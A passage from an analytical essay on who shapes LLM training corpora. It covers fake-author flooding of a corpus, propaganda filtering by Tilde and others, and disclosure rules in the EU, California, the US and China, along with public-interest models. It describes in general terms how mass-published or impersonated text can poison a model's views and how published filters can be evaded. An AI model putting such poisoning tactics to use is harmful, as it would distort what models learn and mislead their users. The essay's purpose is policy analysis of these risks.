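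DFRLab warns that only complete retraining can fix a model that has absorbed harmful text. That may be true of some hidden behaviours, but it overstates the danger for broad opinions. Flooding a corpus poses a greater risk on obscure subjects.

### Deciding who is genuine

Developers could try to protect a corpus by changing what they count. In the earlier example, residents of a town of 100 people wrote 60 documents for closing the high street to cars, 150 for leaving it open and 2 for closing it on market days only. Suppose the two market-day documents had different authors, so that 92 people wrote something. A car park company then either secretly publishes 100 posts for leaving the street open, under 100 invented names, or publishes a single post promoting a new idea, such as a toll.

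| What counts equally | "Leave it open" before | After 100 fake posts | Share for a new idea with one fake post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document | 71% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Each author | 33% | 68% | 1% |
| Each view | 33% | 33% | 25% |

Counting documents gives the most weight to whoever publishes most. Counting authors is fairer to the residents, but it makes the fake posts much more effective, because names are as easy to invent as posts. Giving each view equal space protects against the hundred posts, but it allows a single post to fill a quarter of the text with an idea that nobody in the town holds.

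The developer could take the shares from a survey of residents instead. The company can't add residents to the town, so its side would stay at 30 percent. But the company would have written 100 of the 250 documents that made up that 30 percent, and could decide which reasons the model learned.

Any rule that gives more weight to people who write little also gives more weight to anyone who can impersonate them. To prevent this, someone has to judge which authors are genuine, and every way of judging harms some people.

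Checking identities would stop most invented residents. It would also remove everyone who has a good reason to write under a false name.

Judging text by how it was produced and published seems better than judging it by its opinions, because a developer can look for automatic translation and mass publication without considering whether it agrees with the text. This approach would catch both the Pravda network and Silverbook's 5,000 novels. That seems consistent, since exempting bulk text with a good message would mean judging opinions. But it would probably miss nine carefully written websites paid for by a government.

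Developers could also exclude particular outlets, but they would need a list they could trust. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to three assistants for *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), and found that 57 percent of answers cited "state-aligned propaganda". FDD's own experts decided which outlets counted as propaganda. They excluded the BBC and included Al Jazeera, which gets most of its funding from Qatar's government and says it is editorially independent. Al Jazeera was the most cited outlet on their list, so leaving it out would have lowered the figure considerably.

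Classifications also change, as Voice of America's did in 2025. Voice of America and its sister stations account for about nine million of the American pages in FineWeb. A developer who removed every outlet now classed as controlled would lose the reporting these stations published during the years they were classed as independent.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, handled Russian propaganda when building an open model for 34 European languages. The company removed websites that the EU or national regulators had banned, but still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian material. So it sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5 percent of the Russian text.

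Tilde's argument is serious because Russian law threatens people who publicly oppose the war with up to 15 years in prison, and its ban on "LGBT propaganda" suppresses nearly everything that departs from the official line. The Russian web therefore shows what people can safely publish, which may be very different from what they think, and a developer who uses it unchanged accepts the censor's selection.

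But the filter worked by topic, so it could also have removed an exile's essay against the war or a gay Russian's memoir, the kind of writing the censors were trying to suppress. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance and public discussion from places such as forums. They also published what they removed and why, so other people can object.

### What governments require

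The EU and California mainly require developers to disclose their training data, the US federal government has set conditions for the models its agencies buy, and China directly controls what training data can contain.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. The European Commission could begin enforcing this only in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. By March 2026 only four providers had published a summary, all with small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Maynard, who has been collecting the summaries, calls the template "deliberately modest" in *What the EU AI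 Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

The template covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes it for requiring only broad size ranges and very little information about licensed data. For instance, a provider has to report whether it used less than 1 billion tokens of text, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more. Olmo 3's corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus a thousandth its size. For scraped text, large providers must list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content taken. The shopkeeper's forum would probably be too small to appear. Providers don't have to report the balance of views in their data.

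California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to the public there. It requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, how the developer cleaned it and whether any of it is synthetic. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to stop the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company appealed. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the appeal court's reasoning to affect other AI transparency laws.

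The United States took a different approach in July 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement rules.

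The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. It barely addresses the corpus. A lean that a model picked up unintentionally from the web would be hard to count as an intentional judgement. The government also has to decide what is neutral, and the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Someone who sees those ideas as ordinary fairness would say the order isn't neutral. Stray and colleagues' method of asking people on both sides to approve an answer would at least give agencies a test that doesn't depend on which party is in office.

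China is the only one of the four to regulate which views a corpus may contain. Its rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Services must also uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that endangers the state. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, developers are to check each source and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Such content includes calls to overthrow the political system. A national standard based on those requirements took effect in November 2025. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

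A rule against sources with too much forbidden content can also exclude a lot of permitted content. If 6 percent of a forum's posts criticise the Communist Party and the assessor counts them as illegal, the developer has to discard the other 94 percent too, including posts about football or rents. This gives developers a reason to prefer sources that are already censored.

None of these rules gives the public a say in what a corpus contains. Copyright holders can opt out under EU law, and Californians can read a summary of the training data. These rights mostly fall on the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation.

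### The limits of disclosure

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a much more detailed list of sources wouldn't make AI developers accountable. The list would show what was in a dataset but not why, and people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. For example, nobody outside the companies developing AI knows how their crawlers choose pages to visit, though research on other crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

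Orr also objects that developers build datasets through trial, error and improvisation, but document the process as a series of orderly steps. Readers can't tell whether someone considered a different filter and rejected it, or whether nobody discussed the question.

Current disclosures fall far short of that standard. OpenAI's California statement lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a list that could describe almost any large model. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similarly general wording from Mistral and Google. Orr calls this kind of compliance "transparency theater", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

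Olmo 3's documentation partly supports his argument. The published recipe suggests that the team set the share of text about politics without considering the balance of opinion, which a list of sources would not have shown. This is a reason to ask for more disclosure rather than to give up on it.

Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* concedes that a minimum standard for disclosing sources won't bring full accountability, but argues that other forms of regulation need it. A regulator can't ask why a developer used a forum, for example, without knowing that it did. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* compares training data to the ingredients of breakfast cereal, which companies have to list whether or not most shoppers read the label. The comparison is a little generous to AI disclosures, because the phrase "publicly available data" doesn't identify any sources, while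 a label can show someone with an allergy what to avoid.

Researchers' work with open data is the best argument for disclosure. DFRLab found the Pravda network's pages because Common Crawl lets anyone search its archive, and Li and colleagues could measure the loss of independent state media because FineWeb is public. Outside researchers can't do the same with a closed commercial corpus. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* attributes developers' growing secrecy to competition and fear of legal liability.

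Publishing a filter also helps people who want to get past it. Graf and colleagues warn that developers of open models are more exposed for this reason. A sensible compromise would be to publish the sources, the amount removed at each stage and the reasons for each choice, but give the details of spam detection only to independent auditors. The auditors could then check whether each serious view on a subject still has enough good documents after filtering, which neither the EU's template nor California's law covers.

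### Building a different supply

Rules about disclosure leave the text itself unchanged. Some governments and researchers have instead built corpora and models of their own.

In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of the data was not in English. They published the model, the code and the means to reconstruct the corpus. They also applied websites' current opt-outs to pages crawled before the sites objected, which many developers don't do.

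Removing the old pages of sites that have since opted out respects the owners' wishes, but it also removes reliable journalism, because accurate news outlets opt out far more often than inaccurate ones. A public developer could make up for this by paying newspapers for access. Otherwise, its model may learn about public affairs from whichever sources didn't opt out.

A smaller project can give neglected languages more weight in training, as TildeOpen did. Its developers, Bergmanis and colleagues, had EU funding and time on a public supercomputer in Finland. They wanted to avoid the imbalance of EuroLLM, an earlier European model that devoted half its training data to English and only 9 percent to all the smaller European languages together. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times, and gave every language similar weight at the start and end of training.

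TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words in Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. Two professional editors per language marked the errors in short samples, so the figures are rough. They also don't measure whether a model can explain what Latvians disagree about. Gemma 2 did better than TildeOpen on general knowledge. The developers haven't tested TildeOpen for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages.

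TildeOpen leaves out Catalan, Galician, Welsh and Basque, mainly because its developers couldn't find enough high-quality text. It also leaves out Greek, Armenian and Georgian, because each has its own script. Even an equal share of training would do little for the smallest languages it includes, because repeating the same text doesn't add new speakers. For Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, the team found only about 10 million tokens, compared with 397 billion for English.

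National libraries can supply text that web crawlers never collect. Norway's National Library has digitised most of its collection, and researchers there and at Norwegian universities have tested how copyrighted books and newspapers affect a Norwegian language model. Newspapers and nonfiction improved it, while fiction seemed to make it slightly worse on their tests. Such a collection holds a century of local newspapers, so it may well cover an old argument about a high street. But it contains mostly what editors and publishers chose to print, and a shopkeeper appears only if a reporter quoted her or an editor ran her letter.

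Community projects, such as Te Hiku Media's collection of Māori recordings, can reach people publishers overlooked, and those people know what they are contributing to. These projects need funding and years of building trust, and the volunteers may still be the most confident speakers or those with the most free time.

Councils and oral history archives already hold much of what the web lacks, including objections to road closures from people who have never posted online. But those people agreed to help with a planning decision or a historian's project, so a developer who wanted their words for a corpus would have to go back and ask them.
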